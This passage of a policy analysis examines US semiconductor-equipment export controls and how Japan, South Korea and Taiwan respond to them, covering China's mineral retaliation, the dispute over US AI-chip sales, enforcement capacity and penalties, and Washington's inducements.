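Decree 835 addresses measures by foreign states, and China does not regard Taiwan as a foreign state. China could apply the decree when a Taiwanese company follows an American rule, but it would probably need another law to punish compliance with a Taiwanese rule.

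China has good reasons not to push these conflicts too far. Its electronics industry needs Korean memory, and its chipmakers need Japanese machines and materials. A company that expects punishment for obeying US law may also decide to leave China or not to invest there. The threat of punishment is therefore likely to make companies delay, seek exemptions and lobby against new controls, but less likely to make them openly defy BIS.

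### Rare earths and other minerals

Mineral controls could do more damage than lawsuits because they can stop production far from China. China refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Since April 2025, China has required individual licenses for seven of them, including dysprosium and terbium, which manufacturers use in high-performance magnets.

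The October 2025 rules went further by covering goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as the US foreign direct product rule covers goods made abroad with American technology. A Japanese manufacturer could have needed China's permission to export a product from Japan. Beijing paused these rules for a year in November 2025 as part of its truce with Washington. On November 9, 2026, it extended the pause by two months, as The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* reports.

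China has already responded to chip controls by restricting mineral exports. On December 3, 2024, one day after the United States issued new equipment rules, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It has suspended the ban until January 27, 2027. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund points out in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that China still requires ordinary export licenses and prohibits supplying the US military.

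The ban targeted the United States, which had written the chip rules. China did not impose similar bans on Japan, although Japan's own equipment controls were already more than a year old. China's measures against Japan in 2026 followed the dispute over Taiwan. An ally may therefore expect a milder response if it appears to follow Washington than if it appears to lead. That gives all three governments a reason to let the United States act first.

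The US–China trade truce, the pause in China's October rare-earth rules and BIS's suspension of the Affiliates Rule all expire on January 10, 2027, which makes this a bad time to ask allies for more. If Congress passes the MATCH Act in December, Beijing could respond by letting the rare-earth pause lapse. IO+ reports that observers expect China to retaliate for the act by limiting raw materials. ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever* suggests that a gradual, long-term restriction may be less likely than a sudden one to provoke another rare-earth crisis. But a gradual restriction would give Chinese chipmakers more time to stockpile machines.

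### Selling chips while restricting machines

Allied politicians accuse Washington of a double standard. It wants their toolmakers to give up sales in China, yet it has approved exports of about 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese companies. The Dutch lawmaker Bart Groothuis complained that this "doesn't make any sense", according to a Politico report relayed by Freedom Bunker. IO+ adds that the US government let Nvidia keep selling advanced chips in return for a quarter of the proceeds. Taking that share will make it harder for Washington to persuade allies that it puts security before money.

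Supporters of equipment controls reply that selling chips and selling the equipment to make them are different problems. Nick Brown, who wrote the study of immersion lithography, draws this distinction in his ChinaTalk interview. BIS can refuse the next batch of chips if its policy changes, and the chips already delivered will become outdated, but a lithography machine can keep producing chips for many years even if US policy later changes.

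The size of the chip approvals weakens this reply in the short run. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100. If exporters shipped all 879,000 chips, China would gain almost as much computing power as it has in its stock of Chinese-designed AI chips, which Brown's interviewer Aqib Zakaria put at roughly one million H100 equivalents. Over ten years the distinction is more convincing, because the machines would let China keep adding chips without export approvals.

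American officials can also point out that their own toolmakers already face strict controls, and Zhang lists fair competition among equipment makers as one aim of the MATCH Act. That argument is a reasonable answer to a Japanese company that sells a machine its American rival is barred from selling, but it doesn't explain why Nvidia's customers in China deserve case-by-case review when a Chinese chip factory faces a presumption of denial.

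The administration could defend the H200 approvals by citing their conditions, including the cap on shipments, the laboratory tests and the screening of users. Allies could offer similar conditions for machines, such as inspections to check whether an older machine was still making simple chips. Washington has shown little interest in such arrangements. Commerce was reluctant to license machines for SK Hynix's expansion at Dalian, even though a close ally's company would have run them.

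Congress may remove some of the grounds for this complaint. Lawmakers plan to add a restriction on chip sales to the same defense bill as the MATCH Act. If both stay in the bill, Washington will at least be asking its own chip designers to give up sales too. The complaint will be much harder to answer if Congress drops the chip restriction and keeps the MATCH Act's equipment controls.

The complaint about a double standard is a serious obstacle in Japan but probably a minor one in Taiwan. Japan's toolmakers would bear the cost of tighter equipment controls and gain little from Nvidia's sales. Taiwan gains when Nvidia sells more chips, because TSMC makes them. South Korea's position is mixed, because its companies make most of the memory that AI processors need.

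### Enforcement staff, inspections and penalties

The United States spends more on export controls than its allies do, but few figures are available for comparison. Allen and Goldston report that BIS received $222.4 million in fiscal year 2024, almost twice what Germany planned to give its export control office the following year. They name the responsible agencies in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan but don't give their budgets or staff numbers.

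Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all have officials assigned to enforce export controls, but the structure of their agencies does not show how many shipments those officials can check. In Japan, METI has separate divisions for policy, licensing and inspection. South Korea's trade ministry handles dual-use goods with help from a specialized institute, which gained wider duties in 2024. Taiwan's trade agency works with the defense and finance ministries, among others.

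Despite its larger budget, BIS has problems of its own. Its licensing workload has roughly doubled since 2012, while its budget for that work has barely grown after inflation. In 2024 its head, Alan Estevez, told Congress that staff relied on computer systems from 2006 and 2008. In February 2025 the Justice Department disbanded a unit that prosecuted companies for sanctions and export control violations. An ally that Washington criticizes for weak enforcement could fairly reply that the United States also struggles to enforce its controls.

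Inspections after delivery are especially important for chipmaking machines, because a buyer can move one to an advanced factory without telling the exporting country. Allen and Goldston describe Japanese inspections of exporting companies, which can show what left the country but not how the buyer used it. They do not say how many times, if ever, Japanese, South Korean or Taiwanese officials have visited Chinese factories. Any such visits would depend on China's cooperation.

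A ban on all sales of a machine is easier to enforce than a license with conditions, because officials only have to check whether anyone shipped it. This is one advantage of the MATCH Act's approach. The allies prefer individual licensing, which protects more trade but demands more of the agencies with fewer resources.

The known penalties differ widely. Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act allows up to five years in prison but a fine of only about $92,500. BIS can fine a company twice the value of the sale, though it often settles for far less. In November 2024 it fined the American chipmaker GlobalFoundries $500,000 for supplying a company on the Entity List. Allen and Goldston put the fine at around 3% of the shipments' value, which implies shipments of roughly $17 million. In 2026 Applied Materials paid about 200% of the value of its shipments. Allen and Goldston recommend heavier penalties, including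 prison or personal fines, because large chip companies can absorb small fines. They do not compare maximum penalties in Japan and South Korea.

Public commitments to share information are mostly general. In February 2025 President Trump and Japan's prime minister, Shigeru Ishiba, resolved to keep discussing how to align their export controls. The United States, Japan and South Korea agreed at Camp David in 2023 to cooperate on technology and economic security. Taiwan has made the most specific promise, to hold regular consultations on companies on the US Entity List. These commitments do not show how often an ally warns BIS about a suspicious shipment.

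### What Washington offers and threatens

The clearest reward for adopting US-style controls is joining the 33 countries exempt from BIS's newest equipment rules. Japan is already exempt, so Washington can only threaten to withdraw the exemption. For South Korea and Taiwan, the exemption would mainly help their toolmakers rather than their much larger chipmakers.

Washington has already granted another benefit that it could have used as a reward. Under the November 2026 rule on advanced chips, designers based in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan can qualify as "authorized" and avoid some license requirements, according to Holland & Knight. The three governments did not have to adopt new controls in return. BIS could withdraw this treatment, but that would also disrupt the American companies that do business with those designers.

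Tariffs give Washington more leverage, though they are a clumsy tool. In 2025 Japan and South Korea accepted 15% US tariffs and promised investments of $550 billion and $350 billion, respectively. Both deals mainly covered trade and investment. Only Taiwan's February 2026 agreement is known to have combined lower tariffs with a detailed promise to follow US export controls.

An ally can't be sure that such a bargain will last. On November 25, 2026, the US government announced plans for new tariffs on major trading partners over excess manufacturing capacity, according to VOA. If Washington raises tariffs for one reason after lowering them for another, a government has less reason to adopt export controls in exchange for tariff relief. The threat of tariffs can still lead an ally to make promises, but it is poorly suited to keeping that ally's licensing careful for years.

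The United States also offers membership in Pax Silica, a group it launched in December 2025 to strengthen supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals. Japan and South Korea signed the founding declaration. Taiwan contributed to the first meeting as a guest but did not sign. The declaration states shared aims but sets no binding export rules, so membership alone does little to secure compliance. The group could become more useful if it helped members find minerals outside China, which would weaken one of Beijing's main threats.

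None of these inducements compensates a company for the sales it gives up. Compensation would be expensive, and toolmakers would dispute how much they had lost. Without compensation, governments have to weigh a definite cost to some of their largest companies against benefits that are uncertain or would go to other industries.

### The argument that the difficulty is overstated

Allied companies have strong reasons to follow US rules, whatever their governments do. They need American machines, software, parts and customers, and under the foreign direct product rule a toolmaker usually can't escape American jurisdiction by replacing a few American parts.

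The record supports this view for large companies. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei, an important customer, in 2020 to comply with US controls. Huawei had to leave whole lines of business, and its revenue fell by 23% between 2019 and 2021. Some TSMC dies later reached Huawei through another customer, but this happened because TSMC failed to detect a disguised buyer, not because it refused to comply. In November 2026, TSMC and Samsung paused Chinese deliveries within days of a new US rule.

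Allied governments have also moved much closer to US policy since 2019, when Washington was still trying to stop the sale of one Dutch machine. Japan has added controls on dozens of items. Taiwan has listed Huawei and SMIC and promised to align with US rules. Germany, which had been reluctant to block shipments of optical components, added equipment for dry etching and wafer inspection to its national list in July 2024. German officials told Allen and Goldston they did this to align with the United States.

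South Korea stayed out of the sanctions that followed Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 but joined the much broader controls of 2022. A government's past reluctance is therefore a poor guide to what it will do after a major crisis. A Chinese attack on Taiwan, or even a blockade, could within weeks lead to controls that American diplomats had sought for years without success.

The comparison with Russia has limits, because South Korea sells far more to China than to Russia, and its companies have no chip factories in Russia comparable to those they own in China. Most of the tightening since 2019 has also consisted of adding goods to a list, which is the easiest way to tighten controls, and has done little to stop allied engineers from servicing machines in China.
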